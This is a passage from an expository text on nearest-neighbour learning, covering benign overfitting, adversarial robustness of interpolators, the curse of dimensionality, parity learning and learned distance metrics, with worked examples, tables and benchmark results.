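Averaging over neighbours therefore requires *k* examples that are all close to the new input, whereas a compact model can average over the whole sample. If 10% of the 1,024 questionnaire labels were flipped, the majority rule would disagree with about 102 examples and still give the right label for every possible form. The learner uses all 1,024 examples, wherever they lie, to choose that rule over the other candidates. This advantage depends on the candidates including the right rule or something close to it.

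### Fitting noise without harm

Interpolation seems a natural explanation for the persistent error of 1-NN, because 1-NN interpolates and voting usually does not. Hsu (2019), in *Risk bounds for classification and regression rules that interpolate*, quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, constructed a nearest-neighbour method that fits every label, noisy ones included, and still reaches the Bayes error. Write *r*ᵢ for the distance from the new input to its *i*-th nearest neighbour. The prediction is a weighted vote among *k* neighbours:

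share(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *y*₍ᵢ₎ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = (*r*ₖ₊₁ / *r*ᵢ)^δ

The exponent δ is a small positive number. As the new input approaches a stored example, *r*₁ goes to zero and that example's weight goes to infinity, so the prediction matches its label. A little farther away, the weights are similar and the other neighbours can outvote the nearest one. Mitra also describes a version with logarithmic weights, *w*ᵢ = ln(*r*ₖ₊₁ / *r*ᵢ).

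Logarithmic weights can make the region spoiled by a mislabelled example very small. Suppose stored examples lie one unit apart on a line, and the correct label is 0 everywhere, but one example is labelled 1. 1-NN is wrong for every input within 0.5 of the bad example. With logarithmic weights and *k* = 10, the other nine neighbours have a combined weight of about 6.5, and the bad example outweighs them only for inputs within 0.0074 of it. With *k* = 20, that distance falls to about 0.0000013. The method still returns the wrong label at the bad example itself, but a new input will almost never land close enough to be affected.

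A second method by Belkin and colleagues joins the stored inputs into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates linearly between the labels at the corners. If one corner of an equilateral triangle has the wrong label, 1-NN is wrong on a third of the triangle and this method on a quarter. In ten dimensions, the shares are 1/11 and 1/1,024. The method does not reach the Bayes error in any fixed dimension, but its excess error shrinks as the dimension grows.

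The weighted vote does reach it, under certain conditions:

- The label probability must vary smoothly.
- The inputs must cover their region without gaps or very thin patches.
- *k* must grow at a suitable rate.
- The exponent δ must be below *d*/2.

Under these conditions, the squared error of the estimated label probability falls with *n* at the fastest rate any method can guarantee. Mitra adds that, with suitable settings, the method can beat ordinary *k*-NN.

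The limit on δ stops a single very close neighbour from dominating the vote too often. In Belkin and colleagues' bound, the main noise term is proportional to *d* / ((*d* − 2δ)*k*). With δ = 0.4, the factor *d*/(*d* − 2δ) is about 1.09 for inputs of ten numbers (*d* = 10), so interpolation has almost no effect on the guarantee. For inputs of a single number (*d* = 1), the factor is 5, so the same guarantee requires about five times as many neighbours.

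### When interpolation is harmless

The harmless case, which researchers call benign overfitting, can depend on a narrow choice of settings. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) studied a related method in which all *n* examples vote with weight 1/distance^β. It fits every training label for any positive β. Luc Devroye and colleagues had proved in 1998 that its error against the true labels goes to zero when β = *d*, and Barzilai and colleagues worked out what happens at other values.

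The weight of the *i*-th nearest neighbour is roughly proportional to 1/*i*^(β/*d*). If β is above *d*, these weights have a finite sum, so a fixed number of close neighbours decide the vote, however large the sample. Much as in *k*-NN with a fixed *k*, the error does not go away, but it is small when there is little noise. If β is below *d*, the many distant examples outweigh the few close ones, and for some sources the method has a large error however little noise there is. At β = *d*, the total weight grows without limit, but so slowly that nearby examples still prevail.

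In a test with 2,000 examples on a line, a tenth of the inputs lay in a small region with its own label. As β fell below 1, the error quickly reached 10% at every noise level, because the method missed the whole region. As β rose above 1, the error grew gradually and depended on the noise. On the surface of a sphere, the best β was 2, which matches the surface's two dimensions and not the three coordinates of each point. When the dimension is uncertain, it is therefore safer to overestimate it, since the error rises more slowly when β is too high than when it is too low.

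These results are compatible with those of Belkin and colleagues, whose exponent has to be below *d*/2. The two differ because the cutoff at *k* neighbours prevents distant examples from voting.

Interpolation can also be harmless in models that store no examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, analyse linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the input numbers. If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest norm, a measure of the size of the weights. With the most common norm, based on the sum of squares, fitting noise is harmless if a few strong inputs carry the pattern and many weak ones absorb the noise. The weak inputs must far outnumber the examples, but their total variance must be far smaller than the number of examples.

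Minimising the sum of absolute weights favours more compact solutions, in which most weights are zero. Barzilai and Shamir proved that this can fail badly where minimising the sum of squares succeeds. When each input number has a fixed size and a random sign, the excess error can grow at least in proportion to log *n*. Earlier work had found interpolation with this method harmless, but only for inputs that follow a bell curve.

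Preferring smooth functions can also fail when labels are noisy. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) studied functions that fit every noisy label and are otherwise about as smooth as possible, meaning that their derivatives are small. They proved that, for a fixed number of input dimensions and a certain range of smoothness measures, the excess error stays above a positive constant however large the sample gets. A smooth function cannot drop back immediately after passing through a wrong label, so its predictions for nearby inputs are distorted too. With more examples, each distorted region is smaller but there are more of them, so together they still cover a fixed share of the inputs. The weighted vote avoids this because its predictions spike at a wrong label and recover very close to it.

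A preference for simplicity helps with noisy labels when the learner does not have to fit all of them, as with the majority rule. If the learner must fit every label, the simplest function that does so may generalise worse than a more complicated one with narrow spikes.

### The cost in robustness

A spike is harmless only if new inputs rarely land on it. Spikes make it easy to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. Belkin and colleagues proved that if every input has some chance of a wrong label, then with enough data there is a misclassified point arbitrarily close to any input. This holds even for interpolating methods whose average error approaches the Bayes error. A deliberate search can find these points, even though a random shift will almost never land on one.

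Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, measured this harm for methods that predict numbers. An attacker may move each new input by up to a distance *r*, and the method is scored by its worst squared error within that distance. Peng and Yang proved that for any method that fits the training data exactly or nearly so, the attack adds an error of about *n* × *r*^*d* as long as this quantity, roughly the number of stored examples within the attacker's reach, is small. Once it is around 1, more data no longer brings the error down to zero, because the attacker can usually move the input onto a stored example with a noisy label.

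Their simulations used 80 noisy measurements of the curve *x*³ − *x* between −2 and 2. They compared 1-NN with a smoothing method that fits a polynomial to the examples in a window around the new input, and with an interpolating version of that method whose weights become infinite at the stored examples. The median errors, measured against the true curve, were:

| Method | Fits every label | No attack | Shift of up to 0.05 |
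|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | no | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Smoothing with infinite weights | yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| 1-NN | yes | 0.534 | 0.959 |

Without an attack, the interpolating version was nearly as good as plain smoothing. 1-NN copies one noisy measurement, so its error is close to the variance of the noise, 0.5. With the small shift, the interpolating version's error grew about ninefold, while plain smoothing's error roughly doubled.

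More data can make the interpolating version more vulnerable to an attacker. On a second curve, with shifts of up to 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples reduced the error of plain smoothing from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the error of the interpolating version from 1.233 to 2.246. With 300 examples, about 15 lie within the attacker's reach, and the attacker can choose the worst of them.

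Peng and Yang found a similar pattern in a neural network that predicted cars' fuel consumption from their weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass over the training data, the network's ordinary error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled.

The problem should be milder in many dimensions, where stored examples are far apart. When each input number lies between 0 and 1, the critical shift is of the order of *n*^(−1/*d*). For a million examples that is 0.001 in two dimensions but 0.87 in a hundred, which is no longer small. Real data often vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the protection may be weaker than the number of coordinates implies.

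*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites proofs that linear classifiers and two-layer networks trained on deliberately shifted inputs can fit noisy data and still have nearly optimal error under attack. The proof for linear classifiers assumes moderate shifts and inputs that fall into clusters, whereas Peng and Yang's limit covers the worst case among all smooth curves.

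## Many dimensions, and patterns that neighbours cannot reveal

When inputs have many dimensions, the stored examples are far apart even in a large sample. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach a mislabelled example, but the nearest neighbours of a new input may also be too far away to share its label. The number of examples needed to keep neighbours close grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality in 1961, in work on control problems, and statisticians borrowed the phrase.

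### Why neighbourhoods stop being local

*The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) uses the example of inputs spread evenly through a cube with *d* dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds a fraction *p* of the inputs must have sides of length *p*^(1/*d*). To hold 1% of them, it needs sides of 0.01 in one dimension, 0.63 in ten and 0.95 in a hundred. In ten dimensions, a vote among the closest 1% of examples therefore includes examples from most of the range of every coordinate. Halving the sides of that neighbourhood would make it more local, but would leave only about a thousandth of those examples in it.

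For many averages of the Nadaraya–Watson kind, the expected squared error with bandwidth *h*, leaving out label noise, is

error = C₁ / (*n h*ᵈ) + C₂ *h*⁴

The first term is the variance. It shrinks as *n h*ᵈ grows, because that quantity is proportional to the number of examples inside the window. The second term is the squared bias. A wide window makes the first term small and the second large. To find the best compromise, set the derivative with respect to *h* to zero:

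−*d* C₁ / (*n h*^(*d*+1)) + 4 C₂ *h*³ = 0, so *h*^(*d*+4) = *d* C₁ / (4 C₂ *n*)

The best bandwidth is therefore proportional to *n*^(−1/(4+*d*)). With this bandwidth, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the error is proportional to *n*^(−4/(4+*d*)). The error shrinks as *n*^(−0.8) in one dimension, but only as *n*^(−0.17) in twenty.

Suppose *n*₁ examples give a certain accuracy in one dimension. The same accuracy in *d* dimensions takes about *n*₁^((4+*d*)/5) examples, if the constants stay the same:

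| Dimensions | Examples needed to match 100 in one dimension | Increase in examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 250 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 400,000 | 11 times |
| 20 | 4 billion | 64 times |

The constants vary between problems, so the table is only a rough guide. Bengio and LeCun cite a similar formula for *k*-NN classifiers, in which the leading part of the excess over the large-sample error shrinks like *n*^(−2/*d*). Halving that part takes 32 times as many examples in ten dimensions and 1,024 times as many in twenty.

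### A limit on every learner that assumes only smoothness

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that no method can in general learn from far fewer examples than averaging needs if it assumes only that the label probability changes by at most *c* per unit of distance.

The proof uses a grid of points inside the unit cube, spaced 1/*c* apart, which has (*c* + 1)ᵈ points when *c* is a whole number. Any two points are at least 1/*c* apart, and the assumption allows the label probability to change by 1 over that distance. Every possible labelling of the grid therefore satisfies the assumption, even if one point is certainly a yes and the next certainly a no.

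Suppose the source produces only grid points, all equally often, and the sample contains at most half of them. As with the unseen forms of the questionnaire, the labellings that fit the examples split evenly between yes and no on every unseen point. Averaged over these labellings, any learner is wrong on half of the unseen points. Since at least half of the grid is unseen, its average error is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give it an error that high, even though the labels contain no noise and the Bayes error is zero.

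With *c* = 2, each coordinate can be 0, ½ or 1. The grid has 59,049 points in ten dimensions, and about 29,500 examples are not enough. In twenty dimensions, 1.7 billion examples are not enough. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* contains a related lower bound that also grows exponentially with the dimension and holds for any learning algorithm.

The eleven-question form is the same construction with *c* = 1. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the 2,048 ways to fill in the form are the corners of an eleven-dimensional cube, and neighbouring corners are one unit apart. All 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible rules, including majority and parity, satisfy the smoothness assumption with *c* = 1, so the assumption does not help a learner choose among them.

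A neural network that relies only on this assumption does no better than nearest neighbours in the worst case. To do better, a learner needs a further assumption that is true of the source, such as that the rule is short or depends on only a few inputs.

### Nearest neighbours on the questionnaire

Each form has eleven others that differ from it in exactly one answer. The sample of 1,024 draws covers 39% of all forms, so an unseen form has on average about four stored forms one answer away, and only 0.4% of unseen forms have none. 1-NN therefore nearly always labels an unseen form by copying the label of a form that differs in one answer. We assume it picks at random among equally close forms.

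When the hidden rule is majority, changing one answer can change the label only if the form has exactly five or six yes answers, which is true of 45% of forms. If a form has five, changing any of its six no answers to yes flips the majority, so six of its eleven neighbours have the opposite label. The same count holds for a form with six. 1-NN is therefore wrong on about 45% × 6/11, or 25%, of unseen forms.

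When the hidden rule is parity, all eleven neighbours have the wrong label. The table compares the errors of 1-NN and the coin-tossing lookup table. Some new draws are forms already in the sample, and both methods label these correctly.

| Method | Majority, unseen forms | Majority, new draws | Parity, unseen forms | Parity, new draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with coin | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
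| 1-NN | 25% | 15% | 99.6% | 60% |

On parity, always guessing yes would be wrong 50% of the time. 1-NN is wrong more often, even though it has stored the right answer for 39% of the forms.

A larger vote helps on majority. If the program consults every stored form within two answers of the new one, about 26 of them, the error on unseen forms falls below 1%. The same vote also gets parity right almost every time, because the 55 possible forms exactly two answers away all have the right label and outvote the 11 that are one answer away, which have the wrong label. Extending the vote to three answers adds 165 more possible forms with the wrong label, and nearly every prediction is wrong again.

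The trick works only when the sample covers a large share of all possible forms. With thirty questions and 1,024 examples, the stored form closest to a new one typically differs from it in six or seven answers, and 1-NN predicts parity about as well as a coin toss.

Bell-shaped Parzen windows cannot use the trick even with eleven questions. If a form one answer away has weight γ, a form *j* answers away has weight γʲ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the bandwidth. For an unseen form, the expected weight on the right label minus the weight on the wrong one is

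0.39 × (−11γ + 55γ² − 165γ³ + …) = 0.39 × ((1 − γ)¹¹ − 1)

This is negative for every γ, so the vote leans towards the wrong answer at every bandwidth.

### How many bumps a rule needs

A kernel machine learns the weights of its bumps, which makes it more flexible than a nearest-neighbour vote. Bengio and colleagues describe two limits that apply whatever weights it learns.

One result concerns rules whose labels switch back and forth. Michael Schmitt showed in 2002 that when inputs are single numbers, a constant plus *k* bell-shaped bumps of equal width crosses zero at most 2*k* times. Bengio and colleagues extend this to many dimensions by following a straight line through the space of inputs. Along the line, each bump is still a bell curve of the same width, only lower if its centre is off the line, so if the line crosses the boundary between the classes *m* times, the machine needs at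 least *m*/2 bumps. In their example, a line crosses a wavy boundary 19 times, so the machine needs at least 10 bumps, although a single sine function describes the whole boundary.

In a starker case, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1,000, and the label is yes if the whole-number part is even. The label changes 999 times, so a kernel machine needs at least 500 bumps. 1-NN needs a stored example in each of the 1,000 intervals to come close to the rule, and covering them all with random draws takes about 7,500 examples. The input has only one dimension, so the difficulty comes entirely from how often the label changes.

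This limit applies to reproducing the wavy boundary. Bengio and colleagues point out that if most inputs in their example lie far from the waves, a straight boundary, which a machine can produce with two bumps, may be good enough.

The other limit concerns parity on *d* yes/no questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that a sum of a constant and bell-shaped bumps needs at least 2^(*d*−1) bumps to label every form correctly, if all the bumps have the same width and are centred on possible forms.

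The proof starts with a single question, whose two possible forms are no and yes. Parity labels them +1 and −1, because zero is even and one is odd. A bump has height 1 at its own centre and γ at the other form, so the weights *a* and *b* of the two bumps must satisfy

*a* + γ*b* > 0 and *b* + γ*a* < 0

Both can be true only if *a* is positive and *b* is negative. Induction on the number of questions extends this to any *d*, so without a constant, each of the 2ᵈ forms needs its own bump with the same sign as its label.

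Adding a constant reduces the number of bumps needed by at most half. On the 2ᵈ forms, a constant has the same effect as equal bumps on all of them, by symmetry. If more than half of the forms had no bump of their own, at least one of these would be even and at least one odd. Replacing the constant with equal bumps would give both the same weight, but the first part of the proof requires opposite signs. The bound is exact, since a negative constant with a positive bump on every even form classifies every form correctly.

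For eleven questions, the minimum is 1,024 bumps. The sample contains only about 806 different forms, so no kernel machine with bell-shaped bumps centred on its examples can label all 2,048 forms correctly. The two-answer vote can, because its window is flat and the theorem covers only bell-shaped bumps. For thirty questions, the minimum is about 537 million.

The theorem covers only machines that label every form correctly, so it leaves open how well a machine with fewer bumps might do on most of them. Bengio and colleagues also trained a support vector machine on 4,000 different forms with fifteen questions, and it mislabelled 90% of 20,000 unseen forms. Its bumps were narrow enough that it behaved like 1-NN, and just under 90% of the test forms had a stored neighbour one answer away. In all their experiments with parity, the error on new forms was at least 50%.

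If the machine can put bumps anywhere, rather than only on possible forms, *d* + 1 are enough. They sit at equal intervals along the diagonal of the cube, from the form with all no answers to the form with all yes answers, and their weights alternate in sign. The bump closest to a form depends only on how many yes answers the form has, so the sign of that bump's weight gives the parity. For eleven questions this takes 12 bumps instead of 1,024. But ten of them are centred on points such as "3/11 of a yes" on every question, which no one could submit as a form. A learner has to construct these points because they will never appear among its examples.

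### Rules that vary often and are still short

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux argue in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that a rule with many variations can be learned without much prior knowledge of it. A short C program can compute a sine or a parity, however many times the output goes up and down. A learner that preferred functions with short programs (low Kolmogorov complexity) would need few examples to find either. They offer this as an illustration and do not propose building such a learner.

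Parity is an artificial example, but Bengio and LeCun describe a similar difficulty with images. Suppose a program has to find a small motif, 5 pixels by 5, somewhere in a white image of a million pixels. A method that compares whole images needs a stored template for each of about a million positions, and comparing the image with all of them takes 10¹² operations. Sliding a 25-pixel detector across the image takes 25 million. If the image contains two motifs that can move independently, whole-image comparison needs a template for every pair of positions and takes 10¹⁸ operations, while two sliding detectors take 50 million.

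The same problem occurs in a milder form with handwriting. As a W moves sideways across an image, a pixel in the path of its lower half goes from white to black and back four times. A U and an O in the same place have more pixels in common than two copies of the U a few pixels apart, so pixel distance puts the U closer to the O than to the shifted U.

### Data with fewer dimensions than coordinates

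The sample sizes in the table above assume that the inputs spread out in all *d* dimensions, but real inputs often don't. A camera that photographs one object while circling it at a fixed height produces images with a million pixels, but a single number, the angle, determines each image, so the images lie along a curve in the million-dimensional space.

Nearest-neighbour methods benefit from this without any adjustment. They use only the distances between close points, and on a smooth surface these are nearly the same as distances along the surface. The dimension that matters is therefore the surface's own, which researchers call the intrinsic dimension. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proves this for *k*-NN predictions of numbers, showing that the rate at which the error shrinks with more data depends on the intrinsic dimension around each new input.

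*Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) gives error rates for inputs that lie on a smooth surface without edges and with limited curvature. If the surface is three-dimensional and the quantity to predict changes at a limited rate, the error falls like *n*^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes about 32 times as many examples, even if each input is a list of 100 numbers. If the inputs filled all 100 dimensions, it would take about 2¹⁰² times as many. The number of coordinates still matters, because the theorem requires *k* to be more than 256 times that number. With 100 coordinates, that means over 25,600 neighbours, so the guarantee applies only to very large samples.

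Kaban (2016), in *A New Look at Nearest Neighbours*, extends the idea beyond smooth surfaces. The number of examples that 1-NN needs can be exponential in a measure of the input set's complexity. That measure can be much smaller than the number of coordinates, for example when only a few coordinates of each input differ from zero. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) finds that the intrinsic dimension also governs the approximation error of a regression fitted to the *k* nearest examples.

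These results address much of the worst-case pessimism, but two difficulties remain. First, the intrinsic dimension may be high. Bengio and LeCun count six ways of distorting a letter by shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting it, and elastic distortions, stroke widths and writing styles add more. With ten dimensions, the table's figure of 400,000 examples applies again. Second, labels can switch back and forth even when the intrinsic dimension is low, as whole numbers on a line alternate between even and odd. Conversely, many rules with a large number of inputs vary so little that neighbours predict them well.

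### A short rule can be hard to find

Parity seems to favour compact models because the rule fits in one line, but this helps only if a learning program can find the rule. Suppose the label is yes if the number of yes answers within a hidden subset of the eleven questions is even. There are 2,048 possible subsets. Any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all forms, so each random example rules out a given wrong subset with probability one half. After 21 examples, the chance that any wrong subset remains is about 0.1%.

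A program can find the subset without trying every subset, because each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three questions, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be 1 for questions in the subset and 0 for the others. If the form yes-yes-no has an odd count, then *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1. If no-yes-yes has an even count, then *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0. If yes-yes-yes has an even count, then *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0. The first and third equations give *s*₃ = 1, the second then gives *s*₂ = 1, and the first gives *s*₁ = 0. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such systems, finds the subset quickly from a number of examples proportional to the number of questions.

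Neural networks instead usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. This works best if a partly right rule is already somewhat accurate. Majority has this property because the answer to any one question matches the majority label on 62% of forms. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that with parity, a guess that includes ten of the eleven right questions is correct exactly half the time, the same as a guess that includes none, so accuracy does not improve until the whole subset is right.

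Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that any learner using only approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to learn arbitrary parities. The theorem shows that every such learner fails on some parity, but not that it fails on a particular one, such as parity over all the questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses parity to distinguish these learners from methods that examine individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination.

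Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, address that case for networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, which can represent parity over a subset of *s* questions with *s* + 1 hidden units. They proved that gradient descent with small random perturbations, starting from ordinary random weights, needs a number of steps exponential in *s* to make any meaningful progress. The gradient is almost zero for nearly all settings of the weights, so training resembles a random walk. The theorem applies only to large subsets, where *s* is at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the size of the network and the length of training. It also depends on the type of network, since earlier work had shown that gradient descent can learn any parity in a network specially built to carry out Gaussian elimination.

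Even without dead ends, training can also be slow. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers tree-shaped networks that can represent parity and have no misleading low points where training could get stuck. A downhill path to the solution exists, but gradient descent still cannot learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in the number of questions.

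Ordinary networks do succeed when the subset is small. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on 10 to 30 questions, of which two, three or four mattered. Given a suitable step size, every kind found the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. No network found the rule early by luck, so they were not just trying subsets at random. Their weights on the relevant questions were already growing while the error was still near 50%.

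Training time still rose steeply with the number of relevant questions, roughly like *n*ᵏ for *k* relevant questions out of *n*. The number of examples can rise almost as fast. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of gradient descent learns the rule from about *n*^(*k*−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 questions, three of them relevant, that is about a million examples, though a few dozen noiseless ones are enough to determine which of the roughly 166 million possible subsets is right.

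Label noise also rules out the easy solution, Gaussian elimination, which combines many equations, so a few wrong labels can ruin the result. The hidden subset is still the best short explanation of the data, but the fastest general method that *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes for finding it dates from 2003 and needs 2^O(*n*/log *n*) examples and a similar amount of time. Researchers believe the problem is inherently hard, and several cryptographic schemes rely on that assumption.

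## Nearest neighbours with a learned distance

1-NN failed on parity because its distance function put forms with the opposite label closest. Suppose the program instead adds up the yes answers on each form and uses the difference between two totals as the distance. Forms with the same total have the same parity, so 1-NN copies the right label whenever an example has the same total. From the same 1,024 examples, it almost always labels at least 2,046 of the 2,048 possible forms correctly. The possible exceptions are the all-no and all-yes forms, because no other form shares their totals. With this distance, 1-NN also labels every form correctly for majority.

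This distance is itself a short rule. It uses eleven weights, all equal to 1, to turn a form into a total, and one stored form for each of the twelve totals would do as well as all 1,024 examples. Most of the learning happened when someone chose the distance. A training procedure can also choose it, and nearest-neighbour methods with a learned distance often predict very well, but it is less clear whether their accuracy comes from the stored examples or from the distance.

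### How a program learns a distance

The simplest learned distance multiplies every input by a matrix and then measures the ordinary Euclidean distance between the results. The matrix stretches the directions that matter for the label and shrinks the ones that don't.

Kilian Weinberger, John Blitzer and Lawrence Saul introduced a well-known way to find such a matrix, large-margin nearest neighbour, in the mid-2000s. For each training example, the program first picks a few target neighbours, which are examples with the same label that should end up closest to it. It then looks for the matrix that minimises

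Σ D(*i*, *j*) + *c* × Σ max(0, 1 + D(*i*, *j*) − D(*i*, *l*))

Here D is the squared distance after multiplying by the matrix, *j* is a target neighbour of example *i*, *l* is any example with a different label, and *c* is a constant. The first sum pulls target neighbours closer. The second penalises any differently labelled example unless its squared distance from *i* is at least 1 greater than that of every target neighbour. If the target neighbour is at a squared distance of 4 and the other example at 3, the penalty is 2, and it falls to zero once the other example is at 5 or more.

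Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), which Jacob Goldberger and colleagues proposed in 2004, is closer to a Parzen window. For each training example, it takes a Nadaraya–Watson average of the labels of all the other training examples, and it adjusts the matrix until these averages favour the correct labels. It must leave out the example itself, because otherwise each example could predict its own label.

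A neural network can replace the matrix in either method. It turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and the distance between two inputs is the distance between their features. Contrastive training needs no labels. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it in different places, and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and different photographs dissimilar ones. The inductive bias comes from the choice of alterations, since using crops means assuming that cropping a photograph does not change what it shows. DINO, a related method that many recent vision projects use, trains the network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for another crop of the same photograph, without explicitly pushing different photographs apart.

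### Photographs

Comparing images pixel by pixel gave an error of 5.0% on the MNIST digits, but those digits are all centred and roughly the same size. Photographs are much harder to classify this way. The notes for CS231n, a Stanford course on computer vision, report that copying the label of the closest photograph by pixel values is right 38.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two photographs with similar backgrounds can easily be closer in pixel values than two photographs of the same animal.

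Features from a trained network give much better neighbours, even on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *Procedural Core* (2026) uses a standard DINO network, a small vision transformer, as a baseline. After the network had trained for 300 passes over the training photographs, *k*-NN on its features labelled 72.0% of the validation photographs correctly. DINO trains without labels, so the class names came entirely from the stored examples.

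Researchers commonly also test such features with a linear classifier, which they train on top of the network while keeping the network fixed. *CODI* (2026) and *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) use both tests. When Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced DINO in 2021, their small transformer scored 74.5% with *k*-NN and 77.0% with a linear classifier.

Some of that gap may come from the two classifiers' different inputs. According to *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), the DINO procedure for small transformers gives the linear classifier features from the network's last four layers, while *k*-NN usually gets only one summary vector. The *k*-NN scores can also be slightly too high. For example, the procedure in *Growing to See* (2026) tries four values of *k* and reports the best score on the validation photographs, although it picks the best of seven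 linear classifiers in the same way.

The linear classifier is also far smaller than the store. It needs about 1.5 million weights for four layers' worth of features and 1,000 classes, while *k*-NN needs about 490 million numbers, 384 for each of 1.28 million photographs. In the 1998 experiment with LeNet-4, a nearest-neighbour search over the network's features was likewise no more accurate than its ordinary last layer. *ResMem* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 experiment with a similar outcome. Nearest neighbours work when the features are good, but a compact classifier then seems to work at least as well.

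### Tables of data

Most business and medical data come as tables in which each row is an example and the columns hold unrelated quantities, such as age, postcode and blood pressure. Rows are hard to compare with a simple distance because the units are arbitrary and many columns may be irrelevant.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 such datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It rates methods with the Elo system from chess, where a lead of 400 points means a method should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with default settings is rated 1,000 by definition. Tuned versions of a method use the best of about 200 settings, and ensembled versions combine several settings.

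Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings of 99 entries, including these:

| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-NN | 631 | 888 | 993 |
| Linear model | 861 | 949 | 988 |
| ModernNCA (learned distance) | 1,242 | 1,340 | 1,368 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | – | – |

Plain *k*-NN with default settings came last. Even its best version should lose to the best version of ModernNCA on about nine datasets out of ten. But the linear model, the most compact method in the table, did no better than *k*-NN once both were tuned and ensembled, so a compact model of the wrong form can predict as badly as *k*-NN with a poor distance.

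ModernNCA is NCA with a neural network in place of the matrix. Ye, Yin and colleagues tested it on 300 datasets in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024). It beat plain *k*-NN on 79% of them and lost on 14%. Against CatBoost, one of the strongest tree methods, it won on 114 datasets, tied on 81 and lost on 105. A version with only a matrix also ranked slightly ahead of an ordinary neural network on 27 classification datasets, after the researchers updated the 2004 training procedure and let all the stored examples vote. On tables, then, nearest neighbours with a learned distance generalise about as well as good eager learners.

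Tabular foundation models, such as Kumo-Tabular, hold the ten highest ratings on the benchmark. Their developers train a network in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. To make a prediction on a new table, the network processes the table's labelled rows together with the row in question, without changing its weights. These models are therefore lazy learners with respect to the new table. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that tabular foundation models with different designs reach similar accuracy and make their predictions through simple comparisons of similarity. If that is right, the best methods on the benchmark work much like nearest neighbours with a distance learned in advance from other tables.

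### A language model with a store of examples

A language model predicts the next word of a text. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) combined a trained language model with nearest neighbours, without training it further. They ran the model over a collection of text and stored each word with the model's features for the text before it.

To predict a word, the combined system (kNN-LM) computes the features of the current text and finds the 1,024 closest stored entries. Each entry votes for its own next word with weight e^(−squared distance), which is the Nadaraya–Watson formula again. The system then mixes the two predictions:

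P(word) = λ × P(word from the neighbours) + (1 − λ) × P(word from the model)

In one of their examples, a passage about a New Zealand rugby tour breaks off after "a significant impact on the", and the right next word is "development". The model alone gives this word a probability of 0.124. The store contains a sentence about the same team's captain in which "had a lasting impact on the" is followed by "development". This entry gets almost all the weight, so the neighbours give the word a probability of 0.998. With λ = 0.25, the best value on their main dataset, the mixture gives it about 0.34.

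A language model with a perplexity of 18 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the store reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, a record at the time, although it held only text the model had already trained on. The store had 103 million entries of 1,024 numbers each, over 400 times as many numbers as the model's 247 million parameters. The system searched the store once for every word, so 250,000 words of test text took about 25 minutes.

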